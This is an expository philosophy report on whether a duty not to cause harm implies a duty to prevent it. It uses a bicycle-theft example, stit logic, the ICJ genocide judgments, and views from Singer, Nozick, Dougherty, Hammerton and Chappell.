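# Does a duty not to cause harm imply a duty to prevent it?

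## The question and the terms it needs

A moral prohibition is a duty not to do a certain kind of act, such as stealing or killing. Philosophers disagree about what a prohibition requires of people who don't want to break it themselves but could stop someone else from breaking it. Some think these people have a prevention duty, meaning a duty to stop an act or a harm from occurring, whoever or whatever would cause it. Others think that the prohibition leaves them free to do nothing, or that the answer depends on facts the prohibition does not include. This report refers to the step from "it is wrong to do X" to "others have a duty to prevent X" as the inference. The dispute is over whether the inference holds and, if it does not, what it would need in order to hold.

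### A theft, and five people it might concern

A thief is walking up a street at night towards a house with a bicycle on its porch. The owner is asleep inside. A neighbour across the road sees the thief from her window and guesses that he wants the bicycle. She could knock on the glass or call the police. A guard the owner pays to watch the house is sitting by the gate. The state employs the police and makes the law against theft.

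Theft is wrong, which means that a would-be thief must leave a bicycle alone. Its owner may choose whether to lock it. If she leaves it unlocked, she is careless, but few people would say that she has broken a duty, let alone one that follows from the wrongness of theft.

The guard must act, and it matters why. He took the owner's money and promised to watch the house. Had he never signed the contract, he would be one more person in the street. What he has is a special tie: a role, promise, relationship or earlier act that gives one person a duty to another that strangers lack. People can acquire such ties in less obvious ways than by contract. *Wrongful Observation* (2019) argues, for instance, that *Wrongful Observation* (2019)

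A person who voluntarily and unjustifiably watches someone else commit a degrading wrong can become liable to bear burdens for the victim's sake.

Like the guard, the state has taken on the job of protecting people. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* holds that the state's special responsibilities give its agents extra reasons both to help individual citizens and not to harm them. So if the guard or the police have a duty to prevent harm, that is poor evidence that a duty not to cause harm implies a duty to prevent it, since their duty could come from the contract or the office alone.

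The neighbour is a bystander, a third person who could stop the wrong. She has no contract, no office and no part in the theft. If the wrongness of theft is enough to give others a prevention duty, she has one. A similar case suggests that she may not. In *The Duty to Let Others Do Their Duty*, Goodin (2020) supposes that Tom owes Dick $100 and that Harry had nothing to do with the loan. Tom's duty to repay gives Harry no duty to help him repay and, Goodin adds, ordinarily not even a reason to. Goodin reports this as a commonplace without fully endorsing it, and a debt of $100 is a small matter.

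### What "must prevent" can mean

People who say that the neighbour "must" or "should" stop the thief may have any of four conclusions in mind:

- She has a permission to stop him: she does no wrong if she does.
- She has a pro tanto reason to stop him, a consideration that counts in favour of doing so but that other considerations can outweigh.
- She has a duty to stop him that other considerations can outweigh. She needs a good enough justification for staying quiet, and "I didn't feel like it" will not do.
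- She has a duty all things considered. With everything counted, she acts wrongly if she lets him go ahead.

The last brings the others with it. Nothing forces anyone to travel in the opposite direction.

A permission is the easiest of these to grant because it requires so little. Brownlee (2019), in *Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker*, follows the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld in treating it as only the absence of a duty not to act. In that sense, the neighbour also has a permission to wave at the thief, even if she has no reason to. If the only way to stop him is to use a rifle, she can have a reason to stop him but no permission to use it.

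Permissions also depend on timing. In *Preempting Oneself*, Katz (1999) imagines someone who can predict with very high statistical accuracy that another person will attack him in the somewhat distant future. He may defend himself when the attack comes, but many people have a strong intuition that it would be wrong to shoot the other person now, before that person has formed any violent intention.

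Could a permission turn into a duty when the wrong is bad enough? James Pattison has called the duty to intervene militarily against genocide "a logical corollary of the right to intervene". Steinhoff (2016), in *Is There a Duty to Militarily Intervene to Stop a Genocide?*, replies with a smaller case. Joan tries to shoot Paul because she dislikes his nose. Robert can save Paul at no risk to himself, but only by killing Joan. By attacking Paul, Joan has forfeited her right not to be killed by Robert, so he may kill her. But the forfeiture gives him only a liberty to kill her, which is compatible with a liberty not to.

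Steinhoff is right about the logic. He also doubts that Robert has a duty to kill Joan on any other ground, since many states excuse conscientious objectors from military service, but this is more open to dispute. Paul's danger might give Robert both the permission and the duty, though the duty would then come from the danger, not from the permission.

In Goodin's own proposal, what strangers may or must do about someone else's duty depends on how much is at stake. A stranger who insisted that Tom repay his $100 would be a busybody. When more is at stake, strangers are permitted to insist that people do their duty. When still more is at stake, Goodin suggests, they might have a duty to insist, then a duty to help, and perhaps in the extreme a duty to do the thing themselves. Morality would often permit insisting without requiring it, Goodin argues, because insisting usually burdens the stranger,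 and a permission lets the stranger decide whether to accept that burden.

Similarly, having a reason to prevent a wrong does not always mean having a duty to prevent it. Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, notes that such a reason need not be decisive, and that even a decisive one might not create a duty. If stopping the thief would require a significant sacrifice, it might be morally recommended but not required. In that case, the neighbour who stayed indoors would have done nothing wrong, even though the one who ran out and tackled him would have done something admirable.

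It is harder to distinguish an outweighed duty from no duty at all, because in both cases the person is permitted not to act. Steinhoff distinguishes them by asking whether the person owes compensation. Suppose mercenaries have contracted to defend a minority group against genocide, but keeping the contract would mean abandoning another conflict where they also have contracts and far more lives are at stake. They may break their contract with the group, but they owe it compensation, which shows that they still had a duty to it. Someone who declines to save a stranger because he would lose an arm in the rescue owes the stranger nothing, so Steinhoff concludes that he had no duty in the first place.

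The same contrast applies to the theft. If the guard leaves the gate to pull a child out of a fire, he has acted well, but he should still refund the night's pay. The neighbour who keeps quiet because the thief has a knife has nothing to refund. Compensation is only a rough test, since a contract can settle who gets money back regardless of morality, but it does show a difference that "she didn't have to" hides.

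### What the neighbour would be preventing

By rapping on the glass, the neighbour may prevent both the thief's wrongful act and the harm it would do to the owner. The act can be wrong even when it does little harm. Suppose the owner has forgotten that she has a bicycle and would never miss it. Taking it is still theft, though the harm is hard to find. Or suppose the neighbour sleeps through the theft, finds the bicycle in a ditch at dawn and returns it before the owner wakes. The neighbour has then prevented most of the harm, but not the wrongful act.

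Now suppose that a gale, not a thief, is about to carry the bicycle off the porch and into the river, and the neighbour could drag it inside. The owner would lose the same thing, but nobody is doing wrong. If the neighbour has just as much reason to save the bicycle from the gale as from the thief, then the wrongness of theft adds nothing to her reason to act. Whether it adds anything is disputed. *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?* (2016) considers whether every wrong act gives some reason to prevent it beyond the reasons to spare its victim harm, and concludes that it would be a mistake to value prevention in that way.

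A person can also prevent a wrong of his own. Suppose the thief, sober on Monday, knows he will steal on Friday if he still has his bolt cutters. Throwing them away on Monday would prevent the theft, but it would not count as refraining from it, because there is not yet a theft to refrain from. His position on Monday is a little like the neighbour's, except that the theft would be his own. Unruh, in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, lists cases of letting oneself do harm among the challenges to the doctrine that the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it.

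### Doing and allowing, duties and claims

Doing harm means causing it, while allowing harm means failing to stop it when one could have. In an example from *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, I do harm if I crush your toe with a mallet, and I allow harm if I stand by while someone else crushes it, though I could push him away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* warns against confusing this distinction with several similar ones. One is whether the harm is intended. A neighbour who hates the owner and keeps quiet in the hope that the bicycle is stolen behaves badly, but she still only allows the theft. Another is how hard the harm is to avoid, since a desperate thief may find it harder to walk past the porch than the neighbour would find it to knock on a window. Even the distinction between acting and not acting may not match the one between doing and allowing,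 since an actor can spoil a performance by failing to turn up. Philosophers still disagree about where doing harm ends and allowing it begins.

A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as the thief's duty not to take the bicycle. A positive duty is a duty to provide help or protection, such as the guard's duty to stop him. The inference therefore goes from one person's negative duty to another person's positive duty.

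A person has a claim against someone who owes her something and would wrong her by failing to provide it. The owner has a claim against the thief that he leave her bicycle alone, which is why she is the one wronged if he takes it. She also has a claim to the guard's protection. It is less clear whether she has a claim to the neighbour's protection, and she might lack one even if it would be good of the neighbour to help.

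### Results, constraints and whose reason it is

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong only because of how good or bad their results are. A consequentialist might think the theft is wrong because the owner will lose more than the thief gains. Suppose the neighbour could prevent two equally bad thefts elsewhere by stealing the bicycle herself, with no other effects. A consequentialist would say she should steal it. Counting theft as bad in itself would not change the answer, because one theft is still fewer than two.

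Many people think she may not. They accept a constraint, which is a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would have better results. Deontology is the family of moral views that accept constraints, so a deontologist can tell the neighbour to leave the bicycle alone and let the two thefts happen. Some deontologists regard constraints as absolute, while others think they can be overridden, especially when nothing else will avert a catastrophe (McNaughton and Rawling 2011, *Deontological ethics*). McNaughton and Rawling use "constraint" only for restrictions that do not come from special relationships, which excludes the guard's duties under his contract.

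Whether a constraint on the thief gives the neighbour a reason to stop the theft is a separate question. Greaves (2022), in *Moral reasons to prevent wrongdoing*, calls it "an open question" what theories with constraints should say about reasons to stop others from violating those constraints.

Much of the argument over that question turns on whether a reason belongs to everyone or to someone in particular. An agent-neutral reason or aim is the same for everyone, such as "that there be fewer thefts". An agent-relative one refers back to the person who has it, such as "that I not steal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out a formal version by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who writes reasons as general principles about a person *p* and an act *A*. Adapted to theft, the two kinds look like this:

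- If *A* will reduce the number of thefts, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will keep *p* from stealing, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

In the first, agent-neutral principle, the condition after "if" does not mention *p*. Anyone who could reduce the number of thefts meets it, including the neighbour at her window. In the agent-relative principle, the condition does mention *p*, and the neighbour meets it by stealing nothing, whatever the thief does.

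Other people may share an agent-relative reason. Derek Parfit, who introduced the two terms, said only that they might not. Even if the thief's reason not to steal is agent-relative, the neighbour could still have a reason of her own to stop him.

### Three views of the inference

The first view is that the reason not to cause a harm is how bad the harm is, so anyone who could prevent the same harm has a reason to do so. The second is that a prohibition governs only one's own conduct. Each of us is to "keep our own moral house in order", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), and the neighbour has done that if she steals nothing. Doggett's *Letting Others Do Wrong* (2020) calls the third the Protection View. It holds that a bystander who lets a wrong happen acts wrongly only if the wrong has a victim and the bystander owes that victim protection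 from it.

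## Why the conclusion does not follow from the prohibition alone

In the example of the bicycle on the porch, the inference is that because the thief ought not to steal it, the neighbour ought to see to it that he does not. The first "ought" is about the thief, but the second is about the neighbour. This change is easy to miss in English because people also say "theft ought not to happen", which is about nobody in particular. A notation that records who brings about what makes the change easier to see.

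### The inference in symbols

Stit logic ("stit" abbreviates "sees to it that") is a notation of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* notes that stit theorists mostly leave out actions themselves. They record what a person brings about, but not whether she did it by knocking on a window or calling the police.

*In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) sets three conditions for a person to have seen to it that something happened. The person made an earlier choice, that choice guaranteed the result whatever else happened, and the result could still have failed to happen when the person chose. The last condition rules out seeing to it that the sun rises, because the sunrise was already certain.

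Let *a* be the thief, *b* the neighbour and G the statement "the bicycle is gone". Then [a] G means that the thief sees to it that the bicycle is gone, which we can treat here as stealing it. The sign ¬ means "not", and O(a) means "*a* ought".

| In words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The thief ought to refrain from stealing | O(a) [a] ¬[a] G |
| The neighbour ought to see to it that the thief does not steal | O(b) [b] ¬[a] G |
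| It ought to be that no one steals | O (for every x, ¬[x] G) |

The top line looks clumsy because Belnap and Perloff define refraining as seeing to it that one does not see to something. They take their examples from *The Three Musketeers*. When d'Artagnan's father tells him never to sell the old yellow horse, he gives d'Artagnan a duty to keep himself from selling it, but gives Athos no duty.

The operator O(a) is modelled on the one in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2026), which means "it ought to be the case for agent i that". The thief's line begins with O(a) [a] and the neighbour's with O(b) [b], but both end in ¬[a] G, "the thief does not steal". No rule of logic allows us to replace the first prefix with the second, just as "Tom owes Dick $100" does not imply "Harry owes Dick $100".

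The impersonal claim "it ought to be that no one steals" is not enough to derive a duty to prevent theft from the duty not to steal. The argument would be that the thief ought not to steal, so theft ought not to happen, so whoever can stop it ought to. Both steps need support. A deontologist can accept the thief's duty without thinking that anyone must aim to keep the number of thefts down. And an impersonal "ought" can be true when nobody has a duty to act. It ought to be that no child is born with a painful disease, and this was true long before any doctor could help. Deriving a bystander's duty to stop the theft therefore also requires a principle for assigning duties to particular people.

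Belnap and Perloff point out that "*a* is forbidden to see to it that G" is not in general equivalent to "*a* is obliged to see to it that not G". A thief who walks past the porch without taking the bicycle has obeyed the prohibition, which does not require him to come back and guard the bicycle against the next thief. If the prohibition does not oblige even the thief to protect the bicycle, it would be strange if it obliged the woman across the road to do so.

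### Two people choosing at once

Suppose that at eleven o'clock the thief has a hand on the handlebars and the neighbour is at her window. Each has two options, and they choose at the same moment.

| | Neighbour shouts | Neighbour stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Thief takes the bicycle** | Gone | Gone |
| **Thief walks on** | Still there | Still there |

The thief does his duty only in the bottom row, so he ought not to steal. The neighbour could ensure that he does not steal only if one of her columns had "still there" in every row, and neither does. Van Berkel and Lyon compare ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". In one version, people have a duty to secure something only if they have a choice that would secure it. In that version, the neighbour has no duty to ensure that the thief does not steal, even though he ought not to steal.

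Giving the neighbour more options would not let her guarantee that the theft fails. *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic* (Broersen and Meyer, 2014) identifies the independence of agents as the central axiom of stit theory: when people choose simultaneously, no one's choice can impair anyone else's capacity to choose. Belnap and Perloff, following John von Neumann, picture this as a grid in which one person picks the row, the other picks the column, and every combination is a possible outcome. If the thief picks the row and is free to steal, at least one row has "gone" in every cell. Every column crosses that row, so each of the neighbour's options contains at least one "gone", however many options she has.

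One might object that the neighbour could be on the porch and grab the frame just as the thief does. Belnap and Perloff answer a similar objection, in which Porthos can use some coins to repay a debt, Athos can use them to buy meals, and there aren't enough for both. They reply that if Porthos can repay the debt whatever Athos does, then Athos can't guarantee the meals by his own choice. Likewise, if the neighbour's grip would beat the thief's, the thief was not able to steal the bicycle at that moment. If they are evenly matched, neither can guarantee the outcome.

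To be sure of stopping the thief, the neighbour has to act earlier and change what he is able to do. In one of Belnap and Perloff's examples, the Count de Wardes does this by kidnapping Madame Bonacieux so that she cannot keep a rendezvous. Other methods leave the other person a choice. Cardinal Richelieu makes Monsieur Bonacieux choose between agreeing to spy on his wife and going back to his cell. Madame Bonacieux forbids d'Artagnan to follow her, but he is still able to. Forbidding a thief to steal adds little, because he is already under that prohibition. One can also make an outcome more or less probable without guaranteeing it, as most everyday crime prevention does, including a porch light. If the neighbour has a duty to prevent the theft, it will usually be a duty to make it less likely.

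The neighbour also can't bring it about that the thief refrains from stealing, however early she starts, although she can bring it about that he does not steal. Refraining is something he has to see to himself, and Belnap and Perloff prove that one person can never, in their strict sense, see to it that another person sees to something. If she had already guaranteed the result, he would have no choice left by which to secure it. So the inference would give her a duty to produce a situation without a theft, rather than a duty to produce the refraining that the thief owes.

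### Giving the neighbour time to act

A defender of the inference may not be persuaded by a counterexample that relies on the neighbour's inability to prevent the theft, since nobody thought that people must prevent what they can't. So suppose she sees the thief coming and could stop him by bolting the owner's gate.

| Neighbour at ten | Thief at eleven | Bicycle | Has he kept his duties? | Has she kept hers? |
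|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolts the gate | Cannot get in | Still there | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves it open | Walks on | Still there | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves it open | Takes the bicycle | Gone | No | Yes |

The thief keeps his duties only where he does not steal, so the premise is true. The neighbour can bolt the gate, which guarantees that he does not steal. In the bottom row she lets him steal and still keeps all her duties, so the conclusion is false. The table is consistent, so the premise does not imply the conclusion.

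This does not prove that the neighbour acts permissibly. Someone who thinks she acts wrongly will change the last "yes" to "no", and the new table will be just as consistent. The prohibition on theft determines the entries in the thief's column but not in hers, so filling in hers requires a further premise.

Some versions of stit logic fill this gap automatically. In John Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic*, a single ranking of outcomes determines what everyone ought to do. If the theft ranks below the other two outcomes, and those two are equally good, then the neighbour ought to bolt the gate, because bolting it can't turn out worse than leaving it open and might turn out better. (This argument fails if bolting the gate has any downside, because the best outcome is then the one where she stays in and the thief walks on.) But using the same ranking for everyone is a substantive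 moral assumption. Van Berkel and Lyon describe this traditional approach as rooted in utilitarianism, and a deontologist would want a different one.

### Stopping oneself

A very similar inference does work. A man drives to a party knowing that after six drinks he will lose control of what he does and drive home. He must not drive drunk, so he must prevent it while he is sober, by either handing over his keys or stopping after one drink. If he does neither, he can't excuse himself by saying that at midnight he was no longer able to decide.

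A drinker who concludes that he must give up his keys because he must not drive drunk is relying on a principle about means. If a person ought to achieve an end, and a certain step is necessary for achieving it, then that person ought to take the step. In symbols, O(a) [a] E implies O(a) [a] M when M is necessary for E. By the same principle, a thief ought to throw away his bolt cutters on Monday if nothing else will keep him from stealing on Friday. But if the drinker could still call a taxi at midnight and probably wouldn't, giving up the keys is not strictly necessary, so the principle does not require it, even though keeping them would be reckless.

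The drunk guest's hostess could also keep him from driving, by taking the keys out of his coat. The means principle would require her to do so if she already had a duty to see to it that he does not drive drunk. But that duty is the conclusion of the inference, so it can't also be a premise. The principle derives a person's duty to take the means from that same person's duty to achieve the end, so it can't derive her duty from his.

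Most people would say that a hostess should take her drunk guest's car keys, and they would probably mention the other people on the road or the fact that she poured the drinks. An example without those reasons helps show whether his duty alone gives her one. Suppose he has promised his sister that he will not ring his ex-wife when drunk, and he knows that he will if he has his phone. He ought to leave the phone at home, but his hostess has no duty to confiscate it, even though she could do so as easily as she could take his keys.

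Cruft (2026), in *What are Duties?*, argues that when someone has a duty, his will to break it gives at least some other people no reason against making him comply. He thinks this distinguishes a duty from an ordinary reason. For example, a woman with an ugly grey wall has a reason to paint it but no duty to, so if she declines, her choice deserves some respect from other people just because it is hers. People may still have other reasons not to enforce a duty. Cruft thinks, for example, that political equality protects a person who votes for a fascist party, even though the person has a duty not to.

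If Cruft is right, a prohibition does matter to bystanders, because it means that the drinker's wish to drive does not count against taking his keys. But this only removes an objection to stopping him, and the hostess still needs a reason to do it. Cruft quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that a duty "may be exacted from a person, as one exacts a debt", but a duty to prevent harm would follow only if others were required to exact it.

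### From a duty to prevent to a duty not to do

The reverse inference, from a duty to prevent harm to a duty not to cause it, seems much more plausible. If the guard must stop others from taking the bicycle, surely he must not take it himself.

The International Court of Justice (2007) reasoned this way about genocide in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*. In Article I of the Genocide Convention of 1948, states undertake to prevent and punish genocide, but no article expressly forbids them to commit it. In paragraph 166, the judges held that the Convention forbids it all the same. They reasoned that by agreeing that genocide is a crime under international law, states must logically have undertaken not to commit it. They also thought it would be "paradoxical" if a state had to stop people over whom it merely had some influence from committing genocide, but could commit it through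 its own organs. They concluded that the duty to prevent genocide "necessarily implies" the prohibition.

A duty to stop others from doing something does not logically entail a duty not to do it oneself, because "*b* ought to see to it that *a* does not" and "*b* ought to see to it that *b* does not" are different statements. A gamekeeper with a duty to stop everyone else from shooting the deer may still shoot them himself, because his duty protects the landowner's right to decide who shoots. Whether the conclusion follows depends on why the person must prevent the act. A state must prevent genocide because of what genocide does to its victims, which is the same when the state itself is the killer. Given that reason, the Court's conclusion is very hard to reject. The judges did not rely on logic alone, since they also appealed to the Convention's purpose.

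Four judges rejected the implied prohibition, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007). Shi and Koroma found it absurd that a state would undertake to punish itself. Owada agreed that no one, including a state, should be allowed to commit genocide, but did not think states had accepted responsibility for it under the Genocide Convention. Skotnikov objected to unstated obligations in general, and thought this one unnecessary because a state can already be responsible when people acting for it commit an international crime. The four disagreed with the majority about how to read the Convention, but none argued that states may commit genocide.

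The ICJ did not try to derive a duty to prevent from a prohibition. In paragraph 429 of its judgment, it expressly left open whether states have a general duty to stop others from violating international law. It found a duty to prevent genocide because states had accepted one in writing, much as a guard agrees to protect someone. The drafters had moved the undertaking from the preamble to the first article, which the judges took as confirmation that it created a separate duty.

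The judges also said, in paragraph 430, that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but need not succeed. How much it must do depends partly on its capacity to influence the people involved, which depends in turn on its distance from them and its political ties with them. Under paragraph 431, the duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide.

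The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, so it had complied with the prohibition. They also found, by twelve votes to three, that it had violated its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995.

The ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) again treats the obligation not to commit genocide and the obligation to prevent it separately. On 19 November 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had broken both. According to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, by the UN's Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, the Court found that Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2017 and also failed to prevent genocide by individuals acting alongside its security forces. The first finding rests on a prohibition that the Convention does not spell out. Trapp (2026) notes in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that the Court had never before held a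 state directly responsible for committing genocide.

The judgment may also separate the two duties. In 2007 the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent only if someone commits genocide. According to Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, the Court now recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If a serious risk is enough, a state can breach the duty to prevent even if nobody breaks the prohibition.

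### Premises that would repair the inference

Any of four premises could change the neighbour's last "yes" to a "no" if added to the premise that theft is wrong. The added premise would have to be strong enough to imply that she has a duty, not merely a pro tanto reason.

- **The harm is bad for everyone to allow.** The neighbour must act because the owner would lose her bicycle, so she would have the same duty in the gale.
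- **The victim has a claim to protection.** The owner has a claim against the neighbour as well as against the thief: the neighbour owes it to her to stop him. If the owner has told the neighbour not to bother, the duty may lapse.
- **Wrongdoing itself is everyone's to stop.** Here the neighbour's duty does come from the wrongness of theft. It would cover a theft that left the owner no worse off, and it would not cover the gale.
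- **The person has a special tie.** The neighbour promised to keep an eye on the porch, say, or she borrowed the bicycle that afternoon and left it unlocked.

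## First view: the reason not to harm is also a reason to prevent harm

The thief should leave the bicycle alone because the owner would otherwise lose it. That is a fact about her, and it would be just as true if his cousin or the gale were about to take the bicycle, so it seems to give a reason to anyone who could keep the bicycle on the porch. On the first view, prohibitions on harming people generally work like this, and the neighbour has the same reason to protect the bicycle as the thief has to leave it alone.

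### The argument in steps

1. Stealing the bicycle is wrong because of what it does to the owner.
2. Her loss is bad whoever or whatever brings it about.
3. Anyone who can prevent something bad has a pro tanto reason to prevent it.
4. That reason is equally strong whether a person would cause the loss or merely allow it.
5. If someone can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, she has a duty to prevent it.
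6. So the neighbour has a duty to save the bicycle if she can do it without such a sacrifice.

The fifth step, which turns a reason into a duty, is the principle that Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, applied to famine in East Bengal. In his example, a passer-by sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and ought to wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer thinks it makes no difference how far away the child is or how many other people are nearby. He counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as a possible sacrifice, so someone can accept his principle and still refuse to steal one bicycle to save two. He also offers a weaker principle, which covers only very bad things that we can prevent without giving up anything morally significant. It requires saving the child but probably not a bicycle, so the neighbour's duty needs the stronger principle.

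Many opponents of the first view may already accept the third step. In *The Structure of Ordinary Morality*, Kagan (1989) argues that defenders of ordinary morality believe in a pro tanto reason to promote the good, which always has some weight even when other considerations override it. However, Dougherty (2011) points out in *Agent-neutral deontology* that Judith Jarvis Thomson denies that there is any such property as goodness simpliciter and derives the obligation to help others from something else, such as the virtue of benevolence.

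In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett uses the term "neutrality thesis" for the claim that causing and allowing count alike. The best-known argument for it is James Rachels's pair of cases about a child in a bathtub. The neighbour would have a duty even without the neutrality thesis, because the other steps already lead from the badness of the loss to a duty to prevent it. The thesis adds that her reason to prevent the loss is as strong as the thief's reason not to cause it.

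The argument also does not need the premise that theft is wrong. Singer starts from the badness of suffering and needs no premise about what people must not do. So the first view does not fully support inferring a duty to prevent harm from a duty not to cause it. It bases both duties on the owner's loss, and someone who knew that theft was wrong but not why could not infer a duty to prevent it. Where there is no loss, as with the bicycle whose owner had forgotten it, the argument gives the neighbour no reason to act.

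### Why the duty to prevent is narrower than the prohibition

Even if the thief and the neighbour have equally strong reasons, their duties are not equally extensive, because refraining from harm usually takes no effort or sacrifice, while preventing it usually does. Bennett explains this difference with two stories about a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. In Push, the vehicle is standing still until Agent pushes it over the cliff. In Stayback, it is already rolling, and Agent could stop it with a rock but doesn't.

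Bennett pictures all the ways Agent could move at that moment as points in a square. In Push, only a tiny part of the square leads to the crash. Agent can scratch his ear, walk home or lie down, and the vehicle won't crash. In Stayback, nearly the whole square leads to the crash, and only a few dozen kinds of push or kick would get the rock into place. An instruction not to do something leaves so many options open that some will almost certainly require no sacrifice, while an instruction to do something leaves few, and each of those may require one.

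The same goes for theft. The neighbour can refrain from stealing any bicycle in town, even while asleep, but she can't guard two porches on different streets at once. To prevent a theft, she also has to know that it is happening. In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, Bennett considers the objection that ignorance excuses failures to prevent harm a million times for every time it excuses causing it. He replies that the two are still worth comparing, without denying the imbalance.

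Her duty also depends on what other people do. Singer allows that those who give to famine relief after others have given may owe less, because less is needed. Similarly, if someone at number 12 has already called the police, the neighbour doesn't need to. This is awkward for a consequentialist, because the thief can try the same argument. If a second thief is right behind him and will take the bicycle anyway, the first thief makes the owner no worse off by taking it first. Most people would say that he must still leave it alone.

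Refraining from harm can also require sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* describes a person who can save his own life only by intentionally killing someone innocent. A prohibition on killing would require him to let himself die. But such cases are rare, and most people refrain from burglary, for example, without sacrificing anything.

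### The price of a lock

Suppose a lock costs 50 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a burglary from 2% to 1%. These figures and the values in the table are invented.

| Value at stake | Expected loss without lock | Expected loss with lock | Expected saving | Cost of lock | Duty to fit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50 | No |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Either choice is permissible |
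| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | Yes |

The expected saving is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value at stake, or 0.01 × *V*, which exceeds the cost of the lock when *V* is above 5,000. The burglar must stay out of all three houses. So the prohibition covers the house with 3,000 in it and the duty to prevent harm doesn't, although both come from the same concern about loss.

The table doesn't show who pays for the lock, which matters to a consequentialist only if 50 means more to one person than to another. If the owner of the third house can spare the money as easily as anyone, she is the natural person to buy the lock, and a consequentialist would say she does wrong if she doesn't, though most people would only call her careless.

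The calculation also leaves out the burglar's gain. If he gains 6,000 from a haul that costs the owner 10,000, the net loss is 4,000 and the lock saves 40 in expectation, which is less than it costs. A strict consequentialist has to count his gain. Someone who refuses to count it because he has no right to enjoy stolen goods is no longer just adding up good and bad results. And if the lock sends him next door, it may save nothing overall, so a real calculation would need evidence about how locks and alarms affect burglary overall.

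### Constraints as shared aims

Someone who wants everyone to oppose theft and murder, but doesn't think people should simply produce the best results, might try counting violations of rights as bad in themselves and asking everyone to minimise them. Robert Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still a form of consequentialism, because the good to be maximised includes rights not being violated. Unlike an ordinary consequentialist, someone who cared only about minimising violations would have no reason to bring the bicycle in from the gale, because the gale violates nobody's rights.

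Nozick rejected this view because it would allow someone to punish a man he knew to be innocent in order to stop a mob from violating many more people's rights. He thought of rights as "side-constraints" on action rather than as goals. He still supported protecting rights, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thought the only legitimate state was one that confined itself to protecting rights to life, liberty, property and contract.

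Dougherty tries to keep Nozick's verdict while giving everyone the same aim. In his main case, the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. A deontologist thinks you must not, and might express the constraint in either of two ways:

- Each person should ensure that *she* does not kill to prevent more killings by others.
- Each person should ensure that *no one* kills to prevent more killings by others.

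The first rule is agent-relative and the second is agent-neutral. Under either rule, you must not kill the third stranger. But under the agent-neutral rule, a bystander who could stop you ought to do so, even though she knows that the mafia will then kill the other two.

Dougherty finds this result attractive because people would "share a moral vision" of what should happen. It also answers the complaint that deontologists care more about avoiding wrongdoing themselves than about the people who die. If everyone opposes the killing, your opposition need not come from concern about your own wrongdoing.

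As it stands, though, the rule covers only killings that prevent other killings. It gives the bystander a duty to stop you but no duty to stop the mafia, because the mafia isn't killing to prevent other killings. It also doesn't cover our bicycle thief, or killing one person to save several from an accident. *Two Departures from Consequentialism* (Bennett 1989) observes that deontologists forbid that kind of killing too. A deontologist could add more rules, but a simple rule that everyone should ensure that no one kills leaves open what to do when some killing is unavoidable. If the answer is to minimise the number of killings, that is the utilitarianism of rights again.

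In *Is Agent-Neutral Deontology Possible?*, Hammerton (2017) argues that the same problem arises even for Dougherty's narrow rule. In his example, Tom and Mary are each about to kill someone to prevent more killings, and you can stop them only by committing one such killing yourself. If the rule requires you to ensure that no one kills in this way, it requires the impossible. If it applies only when you can stop all such killings, it gives no guidance here. If it requires you to minimise them, you must kill. And if you must give priority to not killing anyone yourself, the rule is agent-relative after all.

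Hammerton also considers a more elaborate rule, which gives priority to stopping killings that would prevent other killings, and describes a case that the rule doesn't resolve. You and Ethel both want Joe dead, and you share a car. If you leave the keys in one place, Ethel will find them and kill him. If you leave them in the only other place, you will give in to temptation tomorrow and kill him yourself. Hammerton thinks a deontologist must tell you to leave the keys where Ethel will find them.

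This looks like a serious problem for agent-neutral deontology as a classification, but a less serious one for the bystander's duty. On each of Hammerton's four readings of Dougherty's rule, a bystander who can stop a lone killer of this kind simply by grabbing his arm must do so. The car keys example suggests that when a person can't both refrain and prevent, refraining comes first. That conflicts with the neutrality thesis, and it makes the prevention duty both weaker and narrower than the prohibition.

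Richard Chappell is a consequentialist, but he argues in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021) that anyone who accepts constraints should want other people to obey them. He imagines two deontologists watching someone who could push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people. Ard, who thinks of constraints as agent-relative, shouts "Push!" but won't do it himself because it would be wrong. Anders shouts "No!" and perhaps tackles the pusher. Chappell thinks Ard is making a fetish of his own moral purity, and that it would be strange for a moral person to be disappointed when others do as they ought. He uses a similar claim about preferences in *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) to argue that constraints are paradoxical.

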